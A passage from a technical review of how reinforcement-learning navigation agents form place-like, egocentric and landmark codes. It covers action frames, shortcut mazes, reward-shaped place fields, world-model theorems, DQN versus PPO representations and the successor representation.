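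With allocentric actions, an agent that sees a cue three cells ahead has to move east if it is facing east and south if it is facing south. The network therefore has to combine the cue's relative position with the agent's heading. Labash and colleagues' agents had to do the same when they had an egocentric view and allocentric actions. Neither a place-like unit nor an egocentric vector unit combines the two by itself, which may be why few of either formed. A unit tuned to the cue's compass direction and distance would work, but the researchers did not classify such units separately, so any that formed would have been given another label.

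The calculation above uses values, but the part about heading should also apply to agents that learn action probabilities directly, because the best compass direction in guidance doesn't depend on heading either.

### Unfamiliar starts and goals

Agents learned guidance about equally fast with either set of actions, so Vijayabaskaran and Cheng asked whether allocentric actions had some other advantage. They trained guidance agents from a random 80% of the possible starting positions and tested them from the remaining 20%. For aiming, they did the same with goal positions.

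In the guidance task, agents with egocentric actions were less successful from unfamiliar starts. The researchers repeated the test in rooms 4 and 5.5 metres wide, the larger with four times the floor area of the original. The increase in size made little difference to learning during training, but in the test it reduced the success of agents with egocentric actions more than that of agents with allocentric actions.

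The researchers' explanation is that agents with egocentric actions memorise sequences of actions tied to particular views, and that these sequences get longer in a larger room. The values in the table suggest a related explanation. The agents never started from the test positions during training, but they may have crossed them. An agent with egocentric actions would often have crossed them facing only one or two directions, and the right action for one heading may be wrong for another. With allocentric actions, the right move is the same for every heading, although the network still has to recognise the different views as the same place.

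For the aiming task, the researchers removed spatial information from the surroundings in two steps. They first took away the walls, leaving a few point lights, and then replaced those lights with uniform distant lighting. Agents with allocentric actions learned less and did much worse on unfamiliar goals as the landmarks disappeared. Agents with egocentric actions learned equally well in all three versions and did better on unfamiliar goals with fewer landmarks, possibly because the image contained less to distract them from the cue.

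The decline with allocentric actions was probably unavoidable. An agent that can see the cue ahead must still determine whether "ahead" is north or east, and without walls or distinctive lights it has almost no information to go on. A network with memory might work out its heading by moving and tracking how the cue shifts in its view, but this network had no memory. The test therefore shows that allocentric aiming depends on landmarks, not that the agent had learned a less general rule.

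A later review, *A taxonomy of spatial navigation in mammals* (Vijayabaskaran, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), uses such tests to identify how an agent is navigating. An agent that reaches a visible cue may seem to be aiming for it while relying on the walls or the lighting. If it can still reach the cue from new starting points, with the cue in new places and the irrelevant features removed, it is more likely to be extracting the cue's direction and distance.

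Vijayabaskaran and Cheng conclude that the units determined how well their agents generalised. But the agents also differed in their actions, which alone change how much an agent has to learn. Noise injected into place-like units harms performance in allocentric guidance more than noise in other units, though this does not isolate the place-like units' contribution to generalisation. That would require comparing agents with the same actions but different numbers of place-like units.

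### Dropout and the number of place-like units

The researchers did produce such agents using dropout, which switches off a random share of the units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. The share was 35% in most of the simulations, or 17 to 18 of the 50 units. In guidance, more dropout led to more place-like units, up to a maximum at 50%. Beyond that, learning became unstable. In aiming, the share of egocentric vector units hardly changed. The researchers suspect a ceiling effect, because many of these units were already present without dropout.

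Vijayabaskaran and Cheng take the increase as support for their view that place-like units belong to a more general solution, since dropout encourages networks to find such solutions. The increase may also occur because dropout favours redundancy. If any unit may be missing, it helps to have several that cover the same place and work for every heading. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng report how the number of place-like units changed with dropout, but not whether agents with more of them did better from unfamiliar starts, which would have been a better test of the link between these units and generalization.

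The number of place-like units also depends partly on a training setting unrelated to the task or the actions. The percentages are specific to the trained network, and even the combination that produced no place-like units might produce some under a different setting.

### How the definitions and the set-up affect the result

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng treat the action frame as the strategy, which makes the strategy easy to control and keeps it separate from the units, but also makes the allocentric agent's job easier. When the network outputs "north", the simulator moves the agent north whichever way it faces. A robot would first have to work out which way to turn. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng acknowledge this, describing the outputs as high-level decisions that some further system would have to convert into movements. The units just before the outputs may be able to ignore heading partly because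 the simulator accounts for it.

Other researchers use "strategy" differently, so their results are not directly comparable. Parra-Barrero and colleagues use it for a process that divides a journey into smaller goals, and call guidance and aiming "behaviours". Liu and Borisyuk found that the presence of place-like and direction-tuned units in their water-maze agents correlated with navigation strategy, but they identified strategies from how the agents moved, not from which actions were available.

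Vijayabaskaran and colleagues later said that an agent uses guidance only if it can reach different goals. They also recommend moving or rotating the landmarks to check that the agent relies on them. In the 2022 experiment, each agent had a single fixed goal and the landmarks never moved. Such an agent can learn the best action for each position without representing the goal's location separately. The experiment therefore shows which units form when an agent learns to reach one unmarked place, a weaker ability than guidance as later defined.

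The thresholds used to sort the units also limit what the table can show. A unit counts as place-like only if the centre of its field stays almost still as the agent turns, so a network with no place-like units can still contain information about position. The agents solved the guidance task with egocentric actions, where the best turn depends on both position and heading, so their 50 units must have contained some information about position. That information was combined with heading in a way that excluded the units from the place-like class. A decoder trained on the whole layer could have measured how much information about position it contained.

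In later work, place-like units also formed when the agent had more than vision to use. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2025), in *Visual and Goal Vector Signals Interact to Shape Behavior and Spatial Representations*, trained an agent to find an unmarked goal using camera images and a precomputed vector to the goal, which stood in for the result of path integration. They randomly removed one input or the other during part of the training so that the agent could use either alone. Some place-like units needed both inputs to keep their fields, while others needed only one. When the goal is fixed, a vector in compass coordinates determines the agent's position, so a network that receives one could develop place-like units without combining different views. An egocentric vector would first have to be combined with heading, so whether that happened here depends on the vector's frame.

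The agent's lack of memory and the small room with coloured walls may also have affected the 2022 results. In that room, the agent could nearly always determine its position and heading from a single view, whereas the walls in Lin and colleagues' maze looked alike. Their agent had to find a fixed, invisible reward by moving and turning relative to its own heading, so in the terms used here it combined guidance with egocentric actions. Many of its units nevertheless developed place fields.

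This may not contradict the earlier result, because the chains in the agent's memory can produce a field wherever a familiar route leads. Lin and colleagues also plotted activity by position without separating headings. Because the agent's routes converged, it may have crossed many places in much the same direction each time, so a unit that depends on heading could look place-like on their maps. One could test this by placing the trained agent at the same points facing different directions, with the same recent inputs in its memory, and checking whether the fields stay where they are.

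## Landmarks, shortcuts and the number of goals

Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's guidance agents learned to reach one unmarked place in a room that never changed. Liu and Borisyuk also used a single hidden goal in their shortcut study, but the quickest route to it varied from trial to trial. They recorded the agents' activity throughout training, so they could compare when spatial tuning appeared with when the agents learned to navigate well.

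### A wall that sometimes opens

The maze is a square 300 units wide. A long wall separates a corridor along the top from the rest of the maze, and the goal is at the corridor's right end. The agent starts somewhere below the corridor. It can always walk round to the corridor's entrance, and sometimes it can take a shortcut through a gap in the long wall. When the gap is closed, a pink wall fills it. All the other walls are white. The gap is open with probability p in each trial, and each agent trains with one value of p. An agent with p = 0.1 trains with the pink wall in about 90% of trials, and an agent with p = 0.8 in about 20%.

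A study of people inspired this design. Residents of Padua, where the streets are irregular, took shortcuts in a test maze more often than residents of Salt Lake City, where the streets form a grid.

The agent has 12 sight lines, and each one returns the distance and colour of the wall it hits. At each step the agent can turn left or right by about 11 degrees, move forward 10 units or stay put. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal within 200 steps and nothing otherwise. The network has 64 units in each layer, including a GRU layer that feeds both the policy and the value estimate. Liu and Borisyuk trained it with proximal policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method. The method makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the value function predicted, and limits how much the policy changes at each update.

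Agents with a low p take longer to find the goal by chance, so the researchers trained each agent for 6 million steps after its average trial first fell below 180 steps. At 36 points along the way, they tested a frozen copy of the agent on 50 trials with the gap open and 50 with it closed.

All the agents quickly learned the long way round, but how well they learned the shortcut depended on p. By the end of training, agents with p = 0.1 took the shortcut in about half of the trials in which it was open, and agents with p of 0.3 or more took it almost every time.

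### Place tuning comes early

To measure place tuning, Liu and Borisyuk made a 30 × 30 activity map for each GRU unit and rescaled it to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the standard deviation within every 5 × 5 window and called the average of these values the mean local variance. A low score means a unit has similar activity at neighbouring places.

A unit whose activity is consistent across space can score low without having a place field. For example, a unit whose map is +1 in the left half of the maze and −1 in the right half would score about 0.14, because only windows that straddle the boundary contain any variation. A map of random, unsmoothed values would score close to 1.

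The scores fell sharply while the agents were learning the long way round, then levelled off. Use of the shortcut kept improving long afterwards, so consistent place tuning was not enough for the agents to use the shortcut well. Liu and Borisyuk also suggest that such tuning is necessary for basic navigation, because the two developed together. But that could also happen if learning a regular route makes activity more consistent from place to place.

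The emphasis of the maps also changed during training. Liu and Borisyuk sorted the maps into 12 groups by similarity, and one group had a clear peak or dip at the goal. Maps in this group were most common early in training and then declined, while maps centred on the entrance to the corridor became more common. Liu and Borisyuk suggest that the exact location of the goal matters less once an agent knows the routes.

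### Using a landmark strengthens its code

The researchers measured a unit's sensitivity to the pink wall by comparing its map from closed trials with its map from open trials. The two maps look clearly different when the sensitivity score is above about 20.

Sensitivity fell at first, while place tuning was developing. It fell less in agents that encountered the pink wall more often, so frequent exposure seems to have helped preserve the landmark code. Later, agents with a high p learned to use the shortcut and overtook the others, reaching average scores above 20 as their shortcut use approached 100%. Some of the agents with the strongest landmark code at the end had therefore trained with the landmark in only a fifth of their trials.

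This makes sense given the reward. An agent that always takes the long way round acts the same whether or not the wall is there, so it earns no extra reward by distinguishing the two cases, whereas an agent that uses the shortcut has to distinguish them.

However, the score may partly measure behaviour. An agent that uses the shortcut follows different paths in open and closed trials, so it crosses the same places with different headings and recent inputs. A unit tuned to heading would then have two different maps even if it did not respond to the pink wall. Moving the agent along identical paths in both versions of the maze would remove this difference.

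### The route ahead

The code for the agent's route was the last to stabilize. Liu and Borisyuk took the moments when an agent was still below the corridor and divided them by whether it later entered through the entrance or the shortcut. They then measured the distance between the two sets of activity patterns across all 64 units, pairing patterns from the two sets so that the total distance was as small as possible.

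The two sets moved further apart as training went on, and the separation increased with shortcut use. In agents with p = 0.8, shortcut use levelled off at about 90% roughly 2 million steps into training, but the separation kept growing.

A well-trained agent takes the long way when the pink wall is present, so the two sets might differ only in what the agent sees. The separation still increased with skill when the researchers used only open trials. They then made every agent repeat the recorded actions of one agent that had taken the shortcut about 60% of the time. All agents now had the same paths and views, but the separation still grew with training. The differences between agents with different p shrank or disappeared in these tests, which suggests that behaviour had caused part of them.

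Liu and Borisyuk interpret this as a code for the planned route. But an agent repeating another agent's actions is not carrying out its own plan, and an agent on its way to the shortcut often faces a different direction from one on its way to the entrance. The activity may therefore reflect the current heading and recent path as well as the upcoming route. Comparing moments with the same position and heading would help separate these possibilities.

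The researchers describe the route code as a property of the population and did not score single units for it. They found that landmark-sensitive units contributed more to the separation than other units, even in trials without the pink wall. They did not remove any units, so it is unknown whether the agents need this code to choose a route.

### Strategies in the simulated water maze

In their earlier water-maze study, Liu and Borisyuk kept the maze open and varied the landmarks. The hidden platform was always in the south-east corner of a square arena. They labelled examples of five kinds of path by hand and trained an image classifier to recognise them. In direct navigation, the agent makes few detours on its way to the platform. In indirect navigation, it makes some detours before heading there. In corner testing, it goes to a corner, usually the one it is already facing, and corrects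 its course if the platform is not there. In circling, it follows a loop that is likely to cross the platform eventually. The fifth kind, stuck, describes an agent that barely moves.

| Landmarks | Behaviour late in training |
|---|---|
| Four wall colours, or two in an asymmetrical arrangement | Almost always direct |
| Poster on the east wall | Almost always direct, with more corner testing before that |
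| Poster on the north or west wall | A mixture, mainly direct navigation and corner testing |
| Two wall colours in a symmetrical arrangement | About half direct and half corner testing, though some agents later got stuck |
| Identical walls | About 25% direct, 25% corner testing and 50% circling |

The last two rows show that an agent's path does not reveal what it knows. With identical walls, an agent cannot tell the corners apart, so its path is "direct" only when its first guess happens to be right. The classifier was also only about 80% accurate, although it distinguished the first three strategies from circling and being stuck more than 90% of the time.

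The researchers then gave agents in the north-poster arena an auxiliary task to learn alongside reaching the platform. Some agents had to predict a number, such as the distance to the goal or the angle between their heading and east. Others had to choose a category, such as which wall they were facing, which quarter of the arena they were in, or whether north was to their left or right. A third group earned small extra rewards for being near the platform or for exploring.

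Category tasks slowed early learning but improved final performance and nearly eliminated circling. Most number tasks made no significant difference, though predicting the angle to east helped throughout training. The exploration reward helped only early on. Liu and Borisyuk suspect that a useful task has to be neither too hard nor too easy. Agents without an auxiliary task also learned consistently when each update used at least twice as much experience.

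The tasks also affected the units' tuning. Predicting the current quarter of the arena gave the highest place-tuning scores of any category task, and tasks about heading tended to give the highest direction-tuning scores. Agents with higher scores of either kind tended to navigate more directly, and the relationship was stronger for direction than for place. That difference may be specific to this navigation task, because the platform was always in the south-east corner and an agent that could keep heading south-east would often find it.

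These correlations could arise in several ways without the units causing the strategy. The comparison included agents with different auxiliary tasks, which changed both the units and the behaviour. The researchers also made the maps from each agent's own paths, so a circling agent's maps can look like rings because of where it went. They compared the scores only with direct navigation, so the results do not link a particular type of unit to corner testing or circling.

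### How reward reshapes place fields

In the shortcut study, maps with a peak or dip at the goal became less common during training, whereas Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's place-like units were mildly clustered around the goal. *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) studies how reward alone could produce such clustering. The model is given place fields as inputs and adjusts them during training, so it addresses how fields change but not how they first appear.

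On a straight track, field i has the activity

φᵢ(x) = αᵢ² exp(−(x − λᵢ)² / 2σᵢ²)

at position x, where αᵢ sets its height, λᵢ its centre and σᵢ its width. The value estimate is a weighted sum of these activities, v(x) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(x), and a second set of weights determines the actions. After each step, the model computes the prediction error

δ = r + γ v(x′) − v(x)

which is positive when the step turned out better than expected. This error drives changes in both sets of weights and, a hundred times more slowly, in the height, centre and width of each field.

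Kumar and colleagues derived an approximation in which, with their learning rates, the height αᵢ of a field rises by about 0.02 wᵢ², where wᵢ is the field's value weight. If α starts at 0.5, a field with a weight of 1 gains 0.02, while a field with a weight of 3 gains 0.18. Fields near the reward acquire large weights first, so they grow first. The average activity of the fields rose at the goal within the first few trials, when the agent still spent most of its time near the start, and later rose near the start too.

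The fields also grew wider and shifted backwards along the track, as they do in rats. Researchers had explained this shift with the successor representation, a code for each place based on how often the agent is likely to visit every other place afterwards. Kumar and colleagues also trained a version of the model with that code. Its fields were denser where the agent spent more time from the beginning of training, whereas the fields in the reward-driven model were at first densest where the agent spent little time. The two models ended up with similar fields, so recordings made early in learning would be the best way to tell them apart.

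Adjusting the fields helped the agent learn. With 16 fields, an agent whose fields stayed fixed collected the least reward. Adjusting the widths helped most, followed by the heights, while moving the centres brought no significant improvement. Fields can therefore gather at a goal without improving performance much. The benefits of adjusting the fields disappeared as the number of fields grew.

The researchers also moved the goal every 50,000 trials. The agents learned the first two locations well but had trouble with the next three unless the researchers added a little random noise to the fields at each step. Too much noise disrupted navigation. In Lin and colleagues' agent, fields also shifted when the reward moved, but the agent's new routes could explain that shift.

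Evidence from animals fits a role for expected reward. In *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*, place fields were concentrated near the reward site until the animals' expectation of reward fell. The concentration returned when the researchers restored the reward, partly through cells that previously had no fields there. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* offers a possible explanation other than learning from prediction errors. It proposes that the hippocampus receives signals from cells that fire just before or after a reward, and that these inputs produce the extra place fields. In the simulations of *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps*, letting reward modify place cells had only a weak effect and did not substantially improve behaviour, but shifting the cells towards boundaries did help.

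### When an agent must contain a model

All of these agents had one goal at a time. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent able to achieve many complex goals must contain a model of its surroundings. This model gives at least a close approximation of the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, in which every state can be reached from every other. The agent observes the state fully, has at least two actions and acts without randomness. A goal can consist of several sub-goals in sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then to the hall", and can offer alternatives. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent must achieve every goal up to depth n with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ now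 stands for the failure rate. The estimate of P that one can extract from its choices then has an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most about 0.25 when n is 11 and 0.08 when n is 101. An agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough sequences of sub-goals.

The proof recovers the model from a series of choices that the agent makes. Suppose the floor at (4,2) in the small maze is slippery, so that a step east succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The agent must try this step ten times, returning to (4,2) whenever it succeeds. It achieves its goal if it first steps north and then succeeds at most r times, or if it first steps south and then succeeds more than r times. The chance of more than seven successes is 68%, and the chance of more than eight is 38%.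 The best agent therefore starts south for every r up to 7 and north from r = 8, and this switching point shows that the probability of success is close to 0.8.

On an ordinary floor, where a step either always works or never does, P(1 − P) is 0 and so is the error. The recovered model would then show exactly which steps are possible, and therefore where the walls are.

An agent with a single goal does not need to contain such a model. If the goal is always at (5,2), the best step from every other cell is the same whether (1,5) is open or blocked, so a policy can be perfect without containing any information about that cell. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action can be perfect without revealing anything about P, because it only has to pick the action most likely to work.

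Most navigation agents fall between these cases. "Reach the kitchen" counts as one sub-goal no matter how long the walk is, and the bound gives no information when n is 1. The result about short-sighted agents does not apply, because the kitchen may be many steps away. The two theorems do not establish whether an agent that can walk to any single destination must contain a model.

Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the average error still fell as they mastered deeper goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) supports this by proving a similar result for agents that perform well on average. A few goals may be enough in practice if one can read the agent's value estimates as well as its actions. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports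 recovering an accurate model of a simulated two-jointed arm from an agent trained on four goals. Agents that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. However, the researchers varied the size of the network, which could have affected both reward and model accuracy.

Partial observability makes the theorem harder to interpret. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that act partly at random and cannot see the full state, provided δ is below ½. The result holds even if every place looks the same, because the goals refer to the true state and an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. After its first action, it can move at random until it happens to succeed. Cifuentes points out that an agent could be optimal without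 containing a model if the goals referred only to what it observes.

The theorem also leaves open what form the model takes. Richens and colleagues recover it from the agent's choices, and since the network's activity produces those choices, the information must be somewhere in the network. It doesn't have to be in place-like units or be readable by a linear decoder, and the agent doesn't have to use it to plan. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) adds that such proofs recover the model by changing the task given to the agent, so they don't show what its memory contains. If an agent has to work out its task from experience, any such information has to be in its memory.

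## What value learning, policy learning and prediction each favour

An agent's goals limit what information its network must contain, but not how the network arranges it, which also depends on the learning signal. In the small maze, with the goal at (5,2) and compass actions, the best action is east at (1,2), (2,2), (3,2) and (4,2). A network that learns only a policy could therefore have the same activity in all four cells. A network that estimates the value of each cell must have different activity in each of them, because their values are about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. But it could have the same activity at (4,2), (5,1) and (5,3), which are all one step from the goal, even though the best actions there are east, north and south.

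A network that predicts the next cell has to tell all of these cells apart, because each has different neighbours. It can still use similar activity for cells that soon lead to the same places.

Q-learning requires information about both the distance to the goal and the best action, because its estimates depend on both. These are only minimum requirements, and a network with many units can represent far more information than it needs.

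### Two ways for places to be alike

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026), Halvagal, Lee and Chung tested which arrangement training produces. They trained one network with DQN (Q-learning with a deep neural network) and another with PPO (the policy-gradient method that Liu and Borisyuk used), then looked for two kinds of similarity between places.

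They illustrate these with a grid of two by two cells whose goal is in the top right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right. From the top left cell it reaches the goal by moving right, and from the bottom right cell by moving up. If we reflect the grid across the diagonal that runs through the goal, these two cells swap places. If we also swap "up" with "right" and "down" with "left", the task is exactly the same as before. The two cells therefore have the same role in the task, which Halvagal and colleagues call MDP symmetry. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, the standard description of a task by its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.)

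In general, let g be a relabelling of the states and h a relabelling of the actions. The task is symmetric under them if, for every state s, action a and next state s′,

P(s, a, s′) = P(g(s), h(a), g(s′)) and r(s, a) = r(g(s), h(a))

where P is the probability of the transition and r is the reward. The full grid has 16 combinations of state and action. Each has a mirror image with the same value, so an agent that recognised the symmetry would have only eight values to learn.

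Under policy symmetry, two states are alike if the policy chooses the same action in both. The top left and bottom right cells are not alike, because one requires "right" and the other "up". The bottom left cell is two steps from the goal and is its own mirror image, but if the policy chooses "up" there, the cell is like the bottom right one, and if it chooses "right", the cell is like the top left one.

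### DQN and PPO in a branching maze

The main experiment simulated a labyrinth that other researchers had built for mice. The agent has to make six two-way choices to reach the goal, where it receives a reward of 1. At each step it sees the whole labyrinth from above, so it needs no memory. Two branches of the same shape that split off at the same wrong turn are symmetric, because swapping them would not change the task.

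The DQN and PPO networks had the same design up to their outputs, with two convolutional layers followed by two layers of 128 units. The DQN network had one output per action, while the PPO network had separate outputs for the policy and the value estimate. Both agents learned to solve the maze consistently.

Halvagal and colleagues then recorded each network's activity at every position, subtracted the average pattern, and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting patterns for pairs of positions. The similarity is 1 when two patterns have the same proportions and around 0 when they are unrelated. The DQN network had similar activity at symmetric positions but not at positions that merely shared a best action. The PPO network showed the reverse.

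The researchers counted both kinds of pair to check how much they overlapped. Of all pairs, 2.4% were symmetric and 30% shared a best action. Only 5% of the pairs that shared a best action were also symmetric, so symmetry cannot explain why PPO's same-action pairs looked alike.

The overlap is much larger in the other direction, with 62% of the symmetric pairs sharing a best action. If a network grouped positions purely by best action, it would make those pairs similar, and the average similarity for symmetric pairs would be clearly above the average for all pairs. In the PPO network, the two averages were close. So something besides the best action must affect how PPO arranges its activity.

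DQN cannot treat symmetric positions as identical either. The best actions differ in the remaining 38% of symmetric pairs, so the network's activity must differ between the two positions in each of these pairs to produce the right outputs.

It is also unclear whether DQN groups positions by their role in the task or by their value. Halvagal and colleagues note that the two groupings coincide in this maze, because symmetric positions are equally far from the goal. It would be useful to compare positions at the same distance from the goal in branches that split off at different junctions, since these have the same value but are not symmetric.

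### Separating the objective from the data

DQN and PPO also differ in the experience they learn from. DQN stores past steps, including those taken under older policies, and learns from them repeatedly, whereas PPO learns from steps taken with its current policy. To separate this difference from the learning objective, the researchers trained a third agent with Deep SARSA, which learns values, as DQN does, but from the agent's current behaviour, as PPO does.

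They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices and retrained the other two agents in it. In SARSA, as in DQN, symmetric positions produced similar activity patterns, and activity grouped only weakly by action. This is good evidence that the objective matters more than the source of the data. But SARSA needed an extra reward based on the distance to the goal. Symmetric positions share that distance, so the control would be cleaner without the extra reward.

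PPO also learns to estimate value, but its estimates were less accurate than DQN's. Halvagal and colleagues think the policy signal dominates the earlier layers, which the policy and value outputs share. In both agents, the characteristic grouping appeared before performance peaked. Liu and Borisyuk's shortcut agents similarly developed place tuning before they used the shortcut well.

The researchers found a weaker version of the contrast in two other tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and playing the video game *Pong*. They could not work out all the symmetries there, so they compared states with their mirror images. Only DQN's activity was more similar for mirrored states than for random pairs. In the pole task, both networks grouped states by action.

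Factors other than learning from reward also influence such groupings. Halvagal and colleagues described a small maze in text to the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which they had not trained on the task. The model's activity grouped positions by best action however they described the maze. It also grouped symmetric positions more than their depth in the maze explained when the description was a text diagram of the branches, but not when it was a shuffled list of connections.

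### Transfer between games

A network whose activity reflects the symmetries of one task may learn another task with similar symmetries faster. Halvagal and colleagues tested this with three Atari games. They trained each agent on one game for 10 million steps, replaced its output layers and trained it on another. The table shows how these agents' average scores differed from those of agents trained only on the second game.

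| First game → second game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Pong* → *Breakout* | 4.15 to 4.90 | 5.13 to 4.73 |
| *Space Invaders* → *Breakout* | 4.15 to 5.45 | 5.13 to 5.06 |
| *Breakout* → *Pong* | 11.78 to 12.69 | 2.12 to −1.67 |
| *Space Invaders* → *Pong* | 11.78 to 5.89 | 2.12 to −2.05 |
| *Breakout* → *Space Invaders* | 19.27 to 19.29 | 15.72 to 15.17 |
| *Pong* → *Space Invaders* | 19.27 to 20.17 | 15.72 to 16.82 |

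Earlier training raised DQN's average in five of the six cases and PPO's in one. Many of the changes are small compared with the variation between results, and each case had only three training runs. When agents trained on the first game for 200 million steps instead of 10 million, transfer was mostly neutral or harmful.

The researchers link DQN's one large loss to the direction of the symmetry, which is left to right in *Space Invaders* and top to bottom in *Pong*. But the direction also changes in the other three cases involving *Pong*, and DQN's average rose in all of them. Halvagal and colleagues describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation. They suggest training PPO with an added objective that makes symmetric states similar, to see if its transfer improves.

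### Separate networks for policy and value

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) provides an independent check. It compares actor-critic agents whose policy (the actor) and value estimate (the critic) share a network with agents that have a separate network for each. The agents played Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels.

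Garcin and colleagues measured mutual information, which is how much knowing a network's activity reduces uncertainty about something else. The table shows how it changed when they gave PPO separate networks.

| Information about | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| Future reward | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive moments | +23% | −48% |
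| Whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

Garcin and colleagues found that the critic's activity contained more information than the actor's about the particular level and about which moments follow one another. This makes sense because the value of a position depends on everything that lies ahead in that level, whereas the best action may be the same in many levels. Information about a particular layout may therefore be easier to find in a critic than in an actor, though the study did not measure spatial tuning.

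The increase in the actor's information about future reward is surprising, since its network no longer learns to estimate value. Garcin and colleagues traced the increase to the agent's experience. The critic's estimates affect how the policy changes, and the changed policy led the agent to observations that contained more information about future reward. The actor's network did not extract a larger share of that information. A researcher who decoded value from the actor could easily mistake the effect of these different observations for a change in how the network processes its input.

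Separate networks also performed better than a shared network with four times as many weights. These results support the view that value and policy learning favour different information. Giving PPO a separate critic in the labyrinth would test the result found there more directly. If the objective determines how a network groups positions, the critic's activity should resemble DQN's.

These differences make the earlier studies of place-like units harder to compare. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents learned values, while Liu and Borisyuk's learned a policy and a value estimate from a shared recurrent layer. Differences between the two studies' units could therefore come from the learning method as well as from the task or the available actions.

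### The successor representation

Prediction can also provide a code for places. The successor representation, the code of expected visits that Kumar and colleagues compared with their reward-driven model, gives later visits less weight. Let T be a table in which the entry for row s and column s′ is the probability that the agent, following its policy, moves from s to s′ in one step. Multiplying T by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. The successor representation adds them up:

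M = I + γT + γ²T² + … = (I − γT)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which counts the visit to the current state, and γ is the discount factor.

For example, a corridor has three places in a row, A, B and C. An agent that wanders at random always steps from either end to B, and steps from B to A or C with equal probability. Another agent always heads for C, where its trial ends. With γ = 0.5, their successor representations are:

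| Starting place | Wandering: A | B | C | Heading for C: A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

We can check the entry for visits to B from A. A wandering agent that starts at A is certain to be at B after one step, three steps, five steps and so on, so its discounted visits to B add up to 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.031 + …, or about 0.67.

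Some neuroscientists have proposed that place cells in the hippocampus encode this table. In *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making*, a row gives the activity of all the place cells when the animal is in one place, and a column gives one cell's activity across all places. For the wandering agent, the column for B peaks at B and falls off equally on both sides. For the agent heading for C, the same column is 0.5 at A, 1 at B and 0 at C, so the cell's place field extends only backwards along the route. *Toward the biological model of the hippocampus as the successor representation agent* (2020) describes place fields with this shape on one-way tracks, where activity rises gradually and then drops abruptly.

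Multiplying the table by the rewards gives the values. If the reward at C is 1, the values for the agent heading there are in the last column, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) starts counting at the next state instead, so its table is T(I − γT)⁻¹. In the corridor, this gives values of 0.5 for A and 1 for B, which matches the return used for the small maze.

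An agent does not need to know T to learn the table. After each step from s to s_next, it can update the entry for every state s′:

M(s, s′) ← M(s, s′) + α [ 1(s = s′) + γ M(s_next, s′) − M(s, s′) ]

where 1(s = s′) is 1 if the two states are the same and 0 otherwise. This resembles the Q-learning update, with visits taking the place of rewards.

### How policy and reward reshape distances

Walls affect the successor representation by limiting which steps are possible. In the small maze, the inner wall stands between (2,4) and (4,4), so an agent at one will visit the other less often, on average, than it would without the wall.

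M also depends on the policy. In an example maze from Carvalho and colleagues, the expected visits to one place on the way to the goal rise from 0.16 under a random policy to 0.66 under the best policy, while expected visits to places off the best route fall to 0. Reward does not appear in the formula for M, but it affects M by changing the policy, which changes T.

This makes the successor representation useful after some changes but not others. Suppose the reward in the corridor moves from C to A. The first column of the wandering agent's table immediately gives values of 1.17, 0.33 and 0.17 for A, B and C, which increase towards A. For the agent used to heading for C, the values are 1, 0 and 0, so its old table gives it no reason to turn back from B or C. If a new wall blocks the corridor, either agent has to relearn many entries, because the table does not store individual steps.

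*Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues, 2022) compared free exploration with reward-driven navigation. In an open room of 100 cells, a network learned which cells could follow which, and its maps spread out from the starting cell and away from the walls. In a maze with food rewards, a DQN agent's maps stretched along the main corridor towards the rewards and gave very low values to the side arms, which were detours. The room and the maze also had different shapes, so the contrast is not due to reward alone.

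Stoewer and colleagues calculated the reward-trained agent's maps from the probabilities of its next moves, using the formula for M. The maps therefore show which places the agent's behaviour leads to, but not whether any hidden unit had such a map.

For the open room, the researchers also calculated the table's eigenvectors, which are patterns that the table rescales without otherwise changing. They found that these looked like the firing patterns of grid cells. In a square room, though, a random walk tends to produce striped and checkerboard eigenvectors, which lack the triangular lattice of a grid cell's firing.

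### Adding an egocentric successor representation

Most work on the successor representation uses allocentric states, such as the cells of a room. Shani and Dayan (2026), in *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation*, built an agent that also has an egocentric successor representation. Its states are the agent's possible views, and it records which views are likely to follow from the present view and action. A wall directly ahead can look the same in many parts of the room, so the agent can use what it learned from that view in all of them.

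The agent moves through a 20 × 20 grid containing several identical U-shaped barriers. It can step forward or turn by 90 or 180 degrees. At each step, it receives its exact coordinates and a view of the nearby cells ahead and to either side, but it cannot see behind barriers. Every 1,000 trials, the barriers and the reward move.

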